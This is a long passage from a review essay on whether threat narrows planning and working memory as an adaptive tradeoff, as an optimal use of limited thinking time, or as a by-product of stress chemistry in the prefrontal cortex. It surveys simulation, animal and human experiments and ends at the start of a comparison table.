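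On open ground, planning prey survived more often the further it could see. But at every visual range, habit-driven prey did about as well as prey that planned most extensively, because the successful routes were nearly all alike and ran along the edges. Habit also did about as well as planning in dense clutter, which left few routes. Planning clearly outperformed habit only in moderately cluttered terrain, where patches of cover alternated with open space. There the prey could hide behind an obstacle, dodge back and forth as the predator moved, and slip past. When the researchers shortened the planning prey's sight in this terrain, it did no better than habit-driven prey that could see far.

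So the same kind of predator can make planning vital in one landscape and useless in another, which counts against any simple rule that danger calls for less thought. Mugan and MacIver also tested a hybrid strategy in which prey relied on habit in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when entering or crossing well-connected ones. These prey did not differ significantly in survival from prey that planned all the time. A mind can therefore do much less planning with little loss if it plans in the right places.

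In the simulation, prey and predator moved in steps, and planning used up none of the prey's time. Planning still did no better than habit on open ground, which strengthens the case for habit there. In moderate clutter, the advantage of planning might shrink or vanish if planning took time. But the habits were unusually good, because Mugan and MacIver built them from routes that the best planner had already used to survive. The results therefore show how well stored plans can work, but provide little evidence about untaught reflexes. The planner was also limited, as it could look only about six moves ahead when safety was at least fourteen moves away.

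### Choosing between habit and planning

A mind that can use both habit and planning needs a way to choose between them, which researchers call arbitration. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed an influential rule in 2005. As *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning* summarises it, each system estimates the value of each available action, and the system with the more accurate estimates controls the choice. Habit takes over after long training because its estimates have become reliable.

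This rule compares the accuracy of planning and habit, and does not directly account for the time planning takes. Threat would shift control towards habit only if it made planning less reliable, for example by disrupting working memory. On that reading, a frightened person falls back on habit because their planning has already got worse, which is close to the view that narrowing is a side effect of how brains are built.

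Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, add planning time to the rule. They assume planning is slower than habit but gives the true value of an action. The agent plans only if the expected benefit of knowing that value exceeds the reward it would miss while planning.

Suppose a rat has learned to expect 10 pellets in the left arm of a maze and an average of 8 in the right, which is equally likely to hold 4 or 12. Finding out what the right arm holds would lead the rat to switch arms half the time and gain 2 pellets when it does, so the information is worth 1 pellet on average. If planning takes two seconds and the rat normally earns 0.3 pellets a second, it gives up 0.6 pellets to plan, which is worthwhile because that is less than the information is worth. At 0.8 pellets a second it would give up 1.6, so it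 should follow its habit. Real rats pause at such junctions and look from one arm to the other, and do so less after long training, which fits this rule.

The rule of Keramati and colleagues measures the loss from delay in missed food, so it needs changing before it covers fear. A frightened rat in a place with little to eat has a low rate of reward, so the rule, taken literally, implies that the rat should deliberate at leisure while the cat approaches. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) point out in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* that the average rate of reward is the right measure of this loss only for an agent trying to maximise that rate. An animal trying to stay alive should instead count the chance of dying in each second of delay, as the worked example does. With that substitution, the rule does favour habit when an attack is close.

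Arbitration between planning and habit need not be all or nothing. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe artificial systems that simulate a few steps ahead and then use habitual values for the rest. A chess player does something similar when she works out three moves and judges the resulting position by feel. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* extends the idea with a model whose plans get gradually shallower as it gains experience. It also criticises the 2011 model's assumption that planning can look infinitely far ahead. If minds work this way, an approaching threat could shorten planning from, say, six steps to two without stopping it.

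All these models imply that a deadline should push people towards habit even when nothing frightens them, but the evidence is unsettled. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) got different results when they made an outcome less desirable than when they changed which response was correct.

### Plans that stop at a loss

People also save effort by abandoning a line of thought when it turns unpleasant. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a game with six positions. The volunteers used two keys to move between positions, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. They had to plan sequences of two to eight moves, with 256 possible sequences at eight moves. The biggest gain was always 140, and it often came right after a big loss, which was 140, 100 or 70 depending on the group.

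The volunteers tended to stop examining a sequence as soon as it reached a big loss. Huys and colleagues call this pruning, because it cuts branches from the tree of possible moves. Pruning did no harm in the group facing losses of 140, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. It reduced earnings in the group facing losses of 70, because a player who continued could lose 70 and then win 140. Yet volunteers pruned as much in the groups where it reduced their earnings as in the group where it did not.

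Huys and colleagues inferred this by fitting mathematical models to people's choices. The best model gave each person one probability of stopping after a big loss and another of stopping anywhere else, along with a learned attraction to positions that had paid well before. It predicted 91 per cent of choices. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, stopping was more likely after a big loss. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but models that allowed for this still needed pruning to explain their choices.

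The researchers compare pruning to the behaviour of pigeons, which keep pecking a light that predicts food even if each peck cancels the food. They call pruning Pavlovian, meaning that the loss triggers it reflexively, regardless of the consequences. The payroll clerk might prune this way if he has already made a mistake. Admitting it would be unpleasant at first but would save his wages later, and he stops considering it at the unpleasant part, before he reaches the benefit.

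This resembles planning less under threat, but the volunteers faced only losses in a game, with no threat of harm if they thought for too long. The losses were also part of the plan they were considering. The experiment is good evidence that people cut planning short when they foresee a bad outcome, but only indirect evidence about how an outside threat affects planning in general.

In one three-move problem, pruning nearly halves the calculation and still leaves one of the two best sequences. A rule like that may do well over a lifetime of problems even if it does badly in a particular game. Working out how much to think also takes effort, so Horvitz and Breese include that effort in their full equations. A mind that can't calculate the value of every computation may do best with a crude rule that it never adjusts. This is a reasonable defence of pruning, but it remains a guess until someone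 shows that the rule works well on the problems people usually face.

### Whether people think the right amount

The models prove that thinking less in danger can be optimal, but not that brains narrow by the optimal amount, or even close to it. In the first row of the worked example, where the danger is slight, the best policy is to think for 3.3 seconds, which gives a survival probability of 0.91. An animal that stopped thinking altogether at the first hint of danger would be right to think less but would go too far, and its survival probability would be only 0.70. An experiment that found only that frightened animals think less could not distinguish between these two policies.

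Trimmer and colleagues set out to show that a simple two-part mood could in principle guide good decisions. They say they have not shown that the brain represents emotions that way.

People seem fairly good at deciding how much to think when nothing threatens them. Russek and colleagues studied more than 12 million online chess games. For each position, they measured the benefit of thinking by comparing the move a chess program chose after a very shallow search with its choice after a search to depth 15. Players spent longer on positions where the deeper search helped more, and stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that people initially tended to plan about as far ahead as the problem required. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* found that people settled for simpler policies as outcomes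 became less predictable. A detailed plan is worth less when events are likely to upset it, so an erratic predator could be a reason to plan less even when it is slow.

Players match the ideal less closely in how they respond to time pressure, which is the factor that matters most in danger. Russek and colleagues used the games to estimate how much a player's chance of winning fell as the clock ran down, and then how quickly an ideal player would move with a given amount of time left. The ideal player speeds up as time runs out. Real players changed their pace less and were slowest in the middle of the game. Memorised openings may explain some of the difference. But players' pace also depended on their initial time limit, even when the time remaining and the position were equivalent, which suggests that they used a rule of thumb. If practised players adjust only roughly to a visible clock,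 there is little reason to assume that a frightened person responds precisely to an attack rate that cannot be observed.

In most laboratory studies of stress, thinking for longer does not put people in more danger. If the ice-water immersion has ended before a memory test begins, for example, delay does almost no harm, so the best amount of narrowing is close to zero. A defender of the computational case can reply that the recent scare has raised the brain's estimate of danger, but testing that reply would require measuring the estimate separately from the poor memory scores.

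A better test would vary the urgency of a threat independently of its severity. Participants would plan a route to avoid a shock. In one condition, the shock would become more likely with every second they spent planning. In the other, it would depend only on the quality of the route. The shock could be mild or strong in each condition. If people use their limited minds well, then in the second condition they should plan longer when the shock is strong than when it is mild. If they plan less, the reason cannot be that delay increases the danger.

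## The case that narrowing is a cost of how brains are built

If frightened people plan less even when planning is safe, the cause may be how their brains are built. On this view, narrowing is a by-product of the chemicals that prepare an animal for danger. These chemicals also disrupt the circuits the animal uses to think, and that disruption never helped it. The most detailed evidence about those circuits comes from Amy Arnsten and other neuroscientists at Yale.

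### How stress quiets prefrontal neurons

In a standard test of working memory, a monkey sees a spot on a screen and has to remember its position after it disappears. Some neurons in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex keep firing throughout the wait. In *The genie in the bottle*, Arnsten, Datta and Wang (2020) attribute this to neurons that respond to the same position and excite one another in a loop, so their activity continues after the spot disappears. Other neurons suppress the cells that prefer different positions, which keeps the memory precise.

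The loop depends on receptors that close slowly and let a lot of calcium into the cell. When experimenters blocked these receptors in monkeys by applying a drug directly to neurons, even a low dose greatly reduced firing in the prefrontal cortex, but it had little effect in the primary visual cortex, where neurons rely on faster receptors. Both too little and too much calcium can reduce firing. *Key Roles of CACNA1C/Cav1.2 and CALB1/Calbindin in Prefrontal Neurons* (Datta, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that blocking one type of calcium channel reduced the firing that working memory needs by about 37 per cent, and that overactivating the channel reduced it by 40 per cent.

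Catecholamines adjust this loop. According to Datta and Arnsten (2019), in *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress*, noradrenaline at moderate levels strengthens firing by holding down cyclic AMP (cAMP), a molecule that relays signals inside cells. Under stress that the animal can do nothing to stop, the effect reverses:

1. Noradrenaline and dopamine reach high levels and activate a different set of receptors.
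2. These receptors raise calcium and cAMP inside the small spines where the neuron receives signals from its neighbours.
3. cAMP causes the cell to release more calcium from its internal stores, and calcium causes it to make more cAMP, so both build up fast.
4. Calcium and cAMP open potassium channels in the spines, which weakens the effect of the neighbours' signals.
5. Each neuron fires less and so excites the others less, and the activity that held the memory fades.

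Cortisol makes this worse by blocking one of the ways the brain clears catecholamines. The same high catecholamine levels strengthen emotional responses in the amygdala and habits in the striatum.

Researchers have measured most of these steps, though in different animals. In monkeys doing a memory task, stimulating the receptors in step 1 reduces the firing of prefrontal neurons, and blocking one kind of channel from step 4 restores it. The evidence that stress raises catecholamines in the prefrontal cortex comes mainly from rats. In people, violent images reduce both working memory and activity in the same part of the cortex. But the human effect is smaller than descriptions of the mechanism suggest. Arnsten (2009) wrote in *Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function* that even mild uncontrollable stress can cause a "rapid and dramatic loss" of prefrontal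 abilities. Shields and colleagues found a much smaller average loss of working memory.

Datta and Arnsten report that a stressor does not release dopamine in the prefrontal cortex if the animal can control it. The payroll clerk has at least some control over his threat, because he can keep his wages by working accurately. If the finding extends to him, he should lose less working memory than a colleague whose supervisor docks wages at random.

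### What might force the brain to work this way

A loop of neurons that excite one another can run out of control. In a simple model, if each trip round the loop returns a fraction g of the activity, the total activity is 1/(1 − g) times the original input. The total is 10 times the input when g is 0.9 and 100 times when g is 0.99, and it grows without limit when g reaches 1. A loop that has to hold a memory after the input has gone needs a g close to 1, so a small increase in g can make its activity run out of control. Datta and Arnsten propose that the potassium channels prevent excessive firing because these circuits have little of the inhibition that normally prevents it.

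Researchers have observed that the channels sit close to the cell's calcium stores. *Inflammatory mechanisms underlying early Alzheimer's disease pathology* (2026) states as fact that the channels act as a brake, but this is a conjecture. If it is right, it would explain why the channels exist, but not why stress opens them. Noradrenaline and dopamine act through their own receptors, and in the monkey experiments they reduced firing that had been normal.

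Saving energy is another possible explanation. In *Dysregulated calcium signaling in the aged primate association cortices*, Arnsten, Perone and colleagues (2025) suggest that the same channels let the brain switch off its energy-hungry prefrontal cortex during fatigue or sickness. That is plausible for an illness lasting days, but much less so for a scare lasting minutes. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If the circuits in question use a tenth of that, switching them off completely for ten minutes saves 1,200 joules, which a person running for their life uses in a second or two. Saving energy can therefore hardly explain why an animal would shut down these neurons in an emergency, though it may explain why brains have so little spare capacity, since an animal has to feed extra neurons all its life.

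Some researchers point to how widely stress chemicals spread. Shansky and Lipps (2013), in *Stress-induced cognitive dysfunction*, describe a flood of hormones and neurotransmitters "throughout the brain". If one concentration has to serve every region, the amount that suits the amygdala may be too much for the prefrontal cortex. The wide release is well established, but it doesn't mean the prefrontal cortex has to suffer, because regions respond differently to the same chemical. Arnsten and colleagues report that dopamine applied to neurons in the primary visual cortex does not change their firing, whereas in the prefrontal cortex a little helps and a lot harms. So evolution can evidently change how neurons respond. Anyone who thinks wide release makes the impairment unavoidable has to explain why prefrontal neurons could not have evolved to benefit from moderate levels and ignore high ones.

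The remaining argument concerns inherited design. Evolution builds new circuits from old parts, and the prefrontal cortex expanded greatly in primates. Researchers have measured that the gene for the slow receptors that let in a lot of calcium is more active in the prefrontal cortex of humans than in that of simpler primates. Arnsten and colleagues propose that the strong calcium signalling behind higher thought also makes these neurons vulnerable to stress and, over a lifetime, to Alzheimer's disease. This may be right, but nobody can rerun evolution to find out whether a primate could have had the ability without the vulnerability.

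The effects of cAMP count against the simplest version of this idea. cAMP strengthens connections between neurons in the hippocampus and the visual cortex, but high levels of it weaken them in the prefrontal cortex. Evolution therefore reworked the old chemistry, and the result was a fast way of silencing the prefrontal circuit.

### Why both sides cite the same mechanism

Datta and Arnsten write that the more reflexive state produced by the loss of prefrontal control "may be advantageous during danger", though it is harmful when a problem needs thought. Arnsten and colleagues gave battle as an example in 2025. Both sides can therefore cite this mechanism, either as the switch that the evolutionary account needs or as the fault that its opponents propose.

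Knowing how threat narrows cognition can't settle whether the narrowing is an adaptive tradeoff or a biological artifact, because the same physical process can be a function in one object and a failure in another. Metal can melt and stop the current in both a fuse and an overheated cable. Only the fuse is designed to do this, and studying the melting wouldn't reveal that difference.

Several facts make the loss of prefrontal function under stress look more like an evolved defence than an accident. The channels open and close quickly, so the loss is reversible. It depends on whether the animal has any control over the stressor, which would make sense for a defence. It occurs in rats, monkeys and people, so selection has probably had tens of millions of years to remove it. There also seems to be a second mechanism. Neuroscience News' *Understanding the Molecules and Brain Circuits Recruited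 by Stressful Experience* reports that acute stress activates certain inhibitory cells in the prefrontal cortex, which damp down the circuits for working memory. Two mechanisms for the same loss would be a little surprising if it were an accident.

But selection may have favoured the switch for another purpose. If it evolved to quiet the prefrontal cortex during sickness or fatigue, stress might now trigger it without any benefit. Drugs that interfere with the switch allow a more direct test, because researchers can see whether an animal that keeps its working memory copes worse with danger.

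### Looking at the thing that hurts

A loss that helps with nothing, not even the threat, would support the by-product view. In 2020, Brian Anderson and M. K. Britton reported what looks like one. They asked 30 people to move their eyes to the odd shape in a display while ignoring a coloured shape. Looking at one colour brought an immediate electric shock half the time, and looking at the other never did. People could have avoided every shock by looking straight at the target, but they looked at the shock colour more often than at the harmless one.

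They may not have realised that they were causing the shocks, in which case watching for the colour would have seemed a reasonable way to brace themselves. Mikhael, Watson and colleagues (2021) tested this in *You Do It to Yourself* with 60 students, using a burst of loud noise instead of a shock. Partway through, they told half the students that the noise came only from looking at a particular colour. These students then looked at that colour much more than at the safe one, and by a wider margin than the students who had not been told. Only 20 per cent of the uninformed group worked out that they had been causing the noise.

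Because the noise followed only half of the glances, some informed students might have kept looking out of curiosity. So in a second experiment the noise followed every glance, and all 27 participants knew this from the start. In the later trials they also earned money for reaching the target quickly. They still looked at the noisy colour more often than the safe one. They took 477 milliseconds to reach the target when the noisy colour was present and 409 when the safe colour was, so they earned less. The bias was stronger in the paid trials, but these always came second, so practice could explain the difference.

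This is good evidence that a threat signal can draw attention against a person's goals, knowledge and interests. The experiments did not measure working memory or planning, so they are not evidence that threat reduces either. Signals of reward draw attention against a person's goals in much the same way, so the effect isn't specific to threat.

Anderson (2021), in *An Adaptive View of Attentional Control*, argues that distraction of this kind is a side effect of rules that are useful in general. A person who automatically turns towards signals of reward and punishment does not have to spend effort keeping them in mind, and can benefit from a pattern before consciously noticing it. Outside a laboratory, looking at a threat, such as a wasp, does not normally provoke it. Anderson does not claim that distraction is itself an adaptation, only that it results from several principles that are. If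 so, distraction is a by-product of a system that selection shaped, and the experiment puts that system in a situation it never evolved to handle.

Without limits, this argument could excuse any distraction. Anderson limits it by predicting that people will get better at ignoring a signal when attending to it clearly leaves them worse off. In one experiment, people who looked at a colour that signalled a reward were too slow to collect the reward, and they learned to ignore that colour better than a neutral one. In another, colours that brought a shock drew attention at first, but people then avoided looking at them for the rest of the trial.

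The second experiment by Mikhael and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this claim. After more than 500 trials, people who knew exactly what caused the noise had still not learned to avoid it. Perhaps people can learn to control where they look next but not their first glance. A delay of 68 milliseconds is also small, though it might matter to someone driving a car.

The broader effects of threat on attention give Anderson's account better support. People under threat are more easily distracted by conspicuous objects but less easily distracted by signals of reward, and one study found that they could direct their attention voluntarily as well as before. If threat simply impaired control of attention, both kinds of distraction should have increased.

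### Monkeys that fail when it matters most

In *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues (2021) found a drop in performance with no danger involved. They trained three rhesus monkeys to reach quickly for a small target and hold still on it for 400 milliseconds. A cue at the start of each trial signalled how much the monkey would get to drink if it succeeded. On 5 per cent of trials, the reward was a jackpot ten times the size of the medium reward.

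All three monkeys did better as the reward rose from small to large. When it rose again to the jackpot, their success rates fell by 25.2, 9.6 and 17.2 per cent. The monkeys always picked the jackpot when they could choose between targets, so they understood what was on offer. One monkey still choked after nearly a month of practice on tasks that included jackpots.

The monkeys failed on jackpot trials mainly because they were too cautious. For bigger rewards, they covered less of the distance with their first fast movement and spent longer homing in on the target. With a jackpot at stake, they more often stopped short or ran out of time. Smoulder and colleagues note that slowing down may be a rational way to improve accuracy, so the monkeys may have been applying a sensible rule too strongly for a task with a deadline. However, they also moved before the signal more often on jackpot trials,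 which caution does not explain.

*A neural basis of choking under pressure* (Smoulder, Marino and colleagues, 2024) later reported recordings from the motor cortex while the monkeys prepared to move. The patterns of activity for different directions grew more distinct as the reward rose from small to large, then became less distinct at the jackpot. Trials on which the monkey fell short tended to follow less distinct patterns. The part of the activity that tracked the size of the reward kept rising up to the jackpot, so the monkeys had not lost interest. Strong motivation seems to have pushed the circuit past the point where it worked best.

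These experiments tested reward, so only part of the result applies to threat. The monkeys risked nothing worse than missing a drink, and the task tested movement rather than working memory. The researchers mention dopamine and noradrenaline as possible causes, which would connect choking to Arnsten's mechanism, but that is speculation. The part that applies to threat is that high stakes alone can worsen performance, even with no predator to watch for and no harm to escape. An account in which performance falls only because the animal diverts its resources to a danger cannot explain this.

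*Under pressure*, a review of high-stakes decisions in people and other species, points out that animals depend on planned, coordinated movement to survive. One might therefore expect selection to have removed choking, but choking may happen too seldom for that if it requires stakes that are both rare and enormous. In the one monkey that Smoulder and colleagues tested on this point, a reward that was only rare, or only huge, caused little or no loss of performance. Rarity is a less convincing explanation for threats to life, which may also be rare but matter far more to whether an animal leaves descendants.

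### Fish with larger forebrains

If narrowing exists because brains have too little capacity, animals with more capacity should cope better with danger. In *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, Boussard, Ahlkvist and colleagues (2025) studied guppies from lines bred for a larger or smaller telencephalon, the forebrain region that fish use for learning and working memory. After five generations, telencephalon volume differed by about 10 per cent between the two sets of lines.

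The researchers released 121 shoals of eight fish, one shoal at a time, into a Y-shaped maze. One arm contained a fishing lure painted to look like a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies. Shoals of fish with larger forebrains took an average of 50.3 seconds to get most of their members into the safe arm, compared with 74.9 seconds for the other shoals. They were no less accurate, since about six or seven of the eight fish chose the safe arm first in both groups.

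Greater boldness probably doesn't explain the difference, since both groups took about equally long to leave the starting area. A general difference in swimming speed doesn't explain it either, because the same shoals swam equally fast in an open tank. Boussard and colleagues think the fish with larger forebrains processed information faster, although they did not test this directly. If they are right, these fish resemble the faster mind in the worked example. Extra capacity was useful with a predator in view, so the guppies evidently had not switched to reflexes that made it irrelevant.

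The experiment does not show that a larger forebrain reduces narrowing. The researchers did not run the maze without a predator, so the large-forebrain fish may be faster at every decision, even when they are not frightened. The lure also never moved, and the choice was easy. Fifty seconds is a long time to decide, and a real pike cichlid might have attacked sooner.

Researchers bred guppies with relatively larger forebrains in only five generations, so the fish already had the genetic variation to evolve them, and inherited design was not keeping the forebrain small. A larger forebrain presumably had some disadvantage that kept it from evolving, but researchers have found no loss in gut size or reproduction in these lines. The disadvantage may appear only when food is short, which it never was in the laboratory.

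## Whether the gains and losses fit a useful tradeoff

If frightened people think less well because their brains have moved capacity to defence, they should get better at something. They might notice danger sooner or stay motionless more reliably while they lose track of a sum. If threat simply disrupted the brain, they would lose some abilities without improving at others. The most useful experiments therefore test many abilities under the same threat.

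Finding both gains and losses would not prove a tradeoff, because the two could occur together without the gain depending on the loss. The by-product account allows for this, since the chemicals that weaken the prefrontal cortex also strengthen responses in the amygdala. In a tradeoff the gain and the loss are linked, so people who gain more should also lose more.

### Waiting for a shock

Robinson, Vytal and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, reviewed experiments that use the threat of electric shock. The experimenter tells volunteers that they may get a shock at any moment during some periods and are safe during others. Shocks are rare, and nothing the volunteers do on the task can cause or prevent them. They do the same task in both periods, so the experimenter can compare each volunteer's performance under threat with their performance when safe. The threat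 also remains present during the test, whereas scores on a test taken after volunteers put a hand in ice water may partly reflect recovery from the stress.

Threat sharpened the senses in several of these experiments, as one would expect if it prepares the brain to detect danger. Within about 10 milliseconds of a sound, the brainstem responded more strongly, and people were quicker to recognise fearful faces, but not happy ones. In an imaging experiment by Brian Cornwell and colleagues, a demanding visual task normally stopped the amygdala from responding more to fearful faces than to neutral ones. Under threat of shock, the amygdala still responded more to fearful faces during the task.

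The clearest loss was in working memory. In the n-back task, people watch a series of items and respond when one matches the item a set number of places earlier. They did worse under threat, more consistently when remembering positions than when remembering words. But threat did not change how many digits people could repeat, so it may interfere more with updating working memory than with its capacity.

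Planning did not get worse under threat in unpublished data that Robinson and colleagues included from their own work with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people work out in their heads how many moves it takes to turn one pattern into another. On five-move problems, volunteers got 32 per cent right under threat and 28 per cent when safe. They took 6.9 seconds under threat and 7.2 when safe, and the researchers concluded that threat had no effect. This is only one task, but it directly tests whether people plan less under threat.

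Robinson and colleagues interpret the whole pattern as a tradeoff that favors harm avoidance over working memory. That fits the sharper senses well, but other results less well. People under threat navigated a virtual maze better, perhaps because navigation helps with escape. Planning would also help with escape, but it did not improve. In another experiment, people who expected a shock chose before they had seen all the options, which is hard to describe as caution.

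### A task that crowds out fear

The n-back task provides some evidence that the gains and losses are linked. When the items are words, the threat of a shock makes people worse at the easier versions but not at the hardest, in which they compare each item with the one three places back. The hardest version also reduces the bodily signs of anxiety. This makes sense if remembering words and worrying about the shock use the same limited capacity, because a task that uses nearly all of it leaves little for worry. It is less clear why worry should harm an easy task that leaves capacity to spare. Perhaps people let their attention drift when a task does not fully occupy them.

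If stress chemicals simply disabled the prefrontal cortex, stress should impair performance most on the hardest version of the task. The experiments that Shields and colleagues pooled came closer to this pattern, with stress harming performance on demanding memory tasks and hardly affecting it on easy ones. Many of those experiments stressed people first and tested them afterwards. Distraction by a current threat may explain more of the loss in the shock experiments, while lingering stress chemicals may explain more of it in the pooled ones.

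In the pooled results, people under stress also got better at holding back a response, though worse at ignoring distractions and switching between rules. The psychologist Junhua Dang argued in a commentary that Shields and colleagues had put some tasks in the wrong categories, which made the contrast between better control of actions and worse control of attention unreliable. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories came from earlier research, and that this research gave Dang's alternative little support. The loss in switching is also uncertain, since *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a brief improvement.

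### Holding still

The threat of shock also makes people better at holding back an automatic response. Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, showed 22 volunteers a symbol every two seconds. The volunteers had to press the space bar for an equals sign and do nothing for an O. Fewer than one symbol in ten was an O, so pressing became automatic. Volunteers held back on 79 per cent of the Os under threat, compared with 70 per cent when safe. With 18 Os in each condition, that is one or two fewer mistakes per person. They pressed about equally fast in both conditions (361 and 359 milliseconds), so they did not gain accuracy by slowing down.

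The researchers connect this improvement with freezing, since a rash movement can be dangerous when a threat is near. But the volunteers also reported fewer thoughts unrelated to the task under threat, so they may have improved just because they daydreamed less. If so, threat helped as Easterbrook described, by removing what was irrelevant to a simple task, and the gain may have nothing to do with defence.

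On either reading, the result is hard to explain on the by-product account. Holding back a response also depends on the prefrontal cortex, so it should have got worse if stress chemicals impaired the whole region. A defender could reply that the impairment may be limited to circuits like the ones Arnsten recorded from, whose neurons hold a position in memory. If these findings carry over to an office, the payroll clerk would be slightly less likely to approve an odd timesheet by reflex, but he would still lose his running total.

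### Memory for places and faces

Bolton and Robinson (2017), in *The impact of threat of shock-induced anxiety on memory encoding and retrieval*, tested a preregistered prediction that threat would impair every kind of memory in their experiment, both when people learned something and when they recalled it. Most of the results from their 86 participants contradicted the prediction.

In one task, boxes on a screen changed colour one after another, in sequences of two to nine, and people then typed the order. They got 73.8 per cent right when they were under threat while both watching and answering, 67.1 per cent when under threat only while answering, and 67.5 per cent when under threat only while watching. The published averages imply a score of about 69.3 per cent when people were safe throughout.

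Memory often works better when the conditions at recall match those at learning. That may explain part of the pattern, since scores were higher in both matched conditions than in either mixed one. But people still scored four or five percentage points higher when they were under threat throughout than when they were safe throughout.

Threat had the opposite effect on memory for faces. People later recognised 81.4 per cent of the faces they had first seen under threat and 84.6 per cent of those they had first seen in safety. Threat did not reliably change their memory for lists of words, or for which person, place and object went together.

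Bolton and Robinson suggest that remembering where things are helps an animal survive danger, while remembering the details of a face matters less. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing results that contradicted their prediction. A face also seems worth remembering if its owner might attack again. And in the n-back experiments, threat most consistently impaired memory for positions. Anyone who explains these results by survival has to show why danger would help someone remember a sequence of places but make it harder to keep updating one.

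### What remains of the shift to habit

A shift from planning to habit would be the clearest form of the tradeoff, because the animal would exchange flexibility for faster, less demanding choices. The idea draws heavily on Schwabe and Wolf's experiments with chocolate milk and orange juice. Participants in the 2009 experiment underwent the stressor before learning which symbols brought which drink, while those in the 2010 experiment underwent it after learning the symbols and eating their fill of one food. *Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions* explains that such tests measure which memory system guides a person's choices rather than how much the person remembers.

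The 2009 effect was large, with stress accounting for roughly a fifth of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The published statistics imply about 60 participants. The replications by Smeets and colleagues could not test the effect, because even their unstressed participants showed no goal-directed behaviour.

The meal explains only part of this. In the first replication, eating one food made both drinks less pleasant, and people then liked the matching drink about as much as the other. In the second, people liked the matching drink less than the other after the meal, yet the unstressed participants still did not clearly avoid its symbol. About four in five participants in the first replication could still say which symbol brought which drink, so forgetting is not the reason. The test also suits only a minority of people, since 20 to 25 per cent of those the researchers screened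 met the original entry criteria, which included liking all the foods.

Zwosta and colleagues' test worked better, because the key presses they had trained did interfere with later choices in both groups. Their data were about five times as likely if stress had no effect on this interference as if it had one. Earlier researchers had reported that the shift depended on cortisol and chronic stress, but Zwosta and colleagues found no effect in people whose cortisol had risen sharply or in people with more chronic stress. Participants had learned half of the responses by avoiding a loss of money, which is closer to acting under threat than earning a reward is, but stress did not strengthen those habits either.

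However, the habits in this experiment were weak. When people could press either key, they chose the right-hand one 70 per cent of the time for pictures they had learned to answer with it, and 64 per cent of the time for pictures they had learned to answer with the left-hand one. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about mild habits, but less about habits people build up over years.

The best recent evidence for a shift comes from *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (2022), by Meier, Staresina and colleagues, including Schwabe. The researchers put some of their 58 participants through a mock job interview and gave the others an easy task. Everyone then played a game in which they traded cards with two alien tribes for cards worth different numbers of points. At three stages, the researchers temporarily made one kind of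 card worthless, so anyone who traded for it lost points. Participants mostly avoided that trade, so the test could detect goal-directed behaviour. By the last stage, though, stressed participants made the worthless trade more often than unstressed ones.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and trained a program to detect when the brain was representing an outcome or a response. Late in the game, stressed participants had weaker outcome signals and stronger response signals than the others, but the two changes were uncorrelated. If the brain had strengthened responses by giving up information about outcomes, people whose response signals grew more should also have lost more of their outcome signals. With 58 people, a weak correlation could easily go undetected, but this result fits two separate effects of stress better than it fits a tradeoff.

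Stress may make people slower to abandon a well-practised action when its outcome changes, at least in some tasks, but the evidence does not support a general switch to habit. The experiment with the equals signs even suggests the opposite, since threat made people better at stopping an automatic response.

### Mice that take their time

Animals can also respond to danger slowly and flexibly. *A Corticothalamic Circuit Trades off Speed for Safety during Decision-Making* describes eight thirsty mice on a track with sugar water at the far end, where the floor gave a mild shock. The mice ran back and forth and often paused to look around and sniff before going on or turning back. They took longest to decide in the last 5 centimetres before the electrified floor, and they took longer to decide to retreat than to advance. A mathematical model fitted to their choices indicated that the mice needed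 more evidence to commit to a decision when they were near the shock.

In six other mice, the researchers used light to suppress a pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, whenever the mouse was in that last stretch. The mice then decided faster, but advanced and retreated in about the same proportions as before. So part of the prefrontal cortex was slowing their decisions when danger was close, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that danger simply switches the region off. However, the electrified floor did not move, so hesitating did the mice no harm.

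An approaching threat is a harder test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice*, imitated a diving bird with a dark disc that expanded overhead when a mouse reached the end of a corridor. Across 3,862 trials with 140 mice, the mice fled immediately in 11.8 per cent, fled after a delay in 43.2 per cent, froze in 5.8 per cent and did not respond in 39.2 per cent. The researchers call the delay an assessment, but a delay doesn't prove that the mouse was assessing anything. The mice also learned within about ten trials that the disc was fairly harmless.

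Better evidence of flexibility comes from trials in which the disc appeared between the mouse and its nest. The mice still ran to the nest, towards the disc. A reflex to run away from anything that looms would have sent them the other way, so they must have taken account of where safety was. This fits the suggestion in *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* that animals work out escape routes in advance.

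Li and colleagues found that the mice responded in much the same way whether the nest was near or far, even when barriers made the route longer. The researchers suggest that the urgency of escape overrides any judgement of distance. If so, this narrowing is efficient, because an animal with only one refuge needs to know where the refuge is, but its distance would rarely change where the animal should run.

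Findings on spatial memory under stress are mixed. In the navigation experiments that Krugers and Joëls cite, stressed rodents and people relied on a single nearby cue. But people under threat of shock did better in the virtual maze. The timing of the stress or the task may explain the difference, but nobody has shown which.

### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Results that an account predicted support it more strongly than results it can explain only afterwards. The table applies this test to the three accounts of narrowing. "Fits" means the account gave a reason to expect the result, "can explain" means the account needs an extra assumption, and "counts against" means the account gave a reason to expect a different result.

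| Result | Evolved defence | Best use of a limited mind | By-product of brain chemistry |
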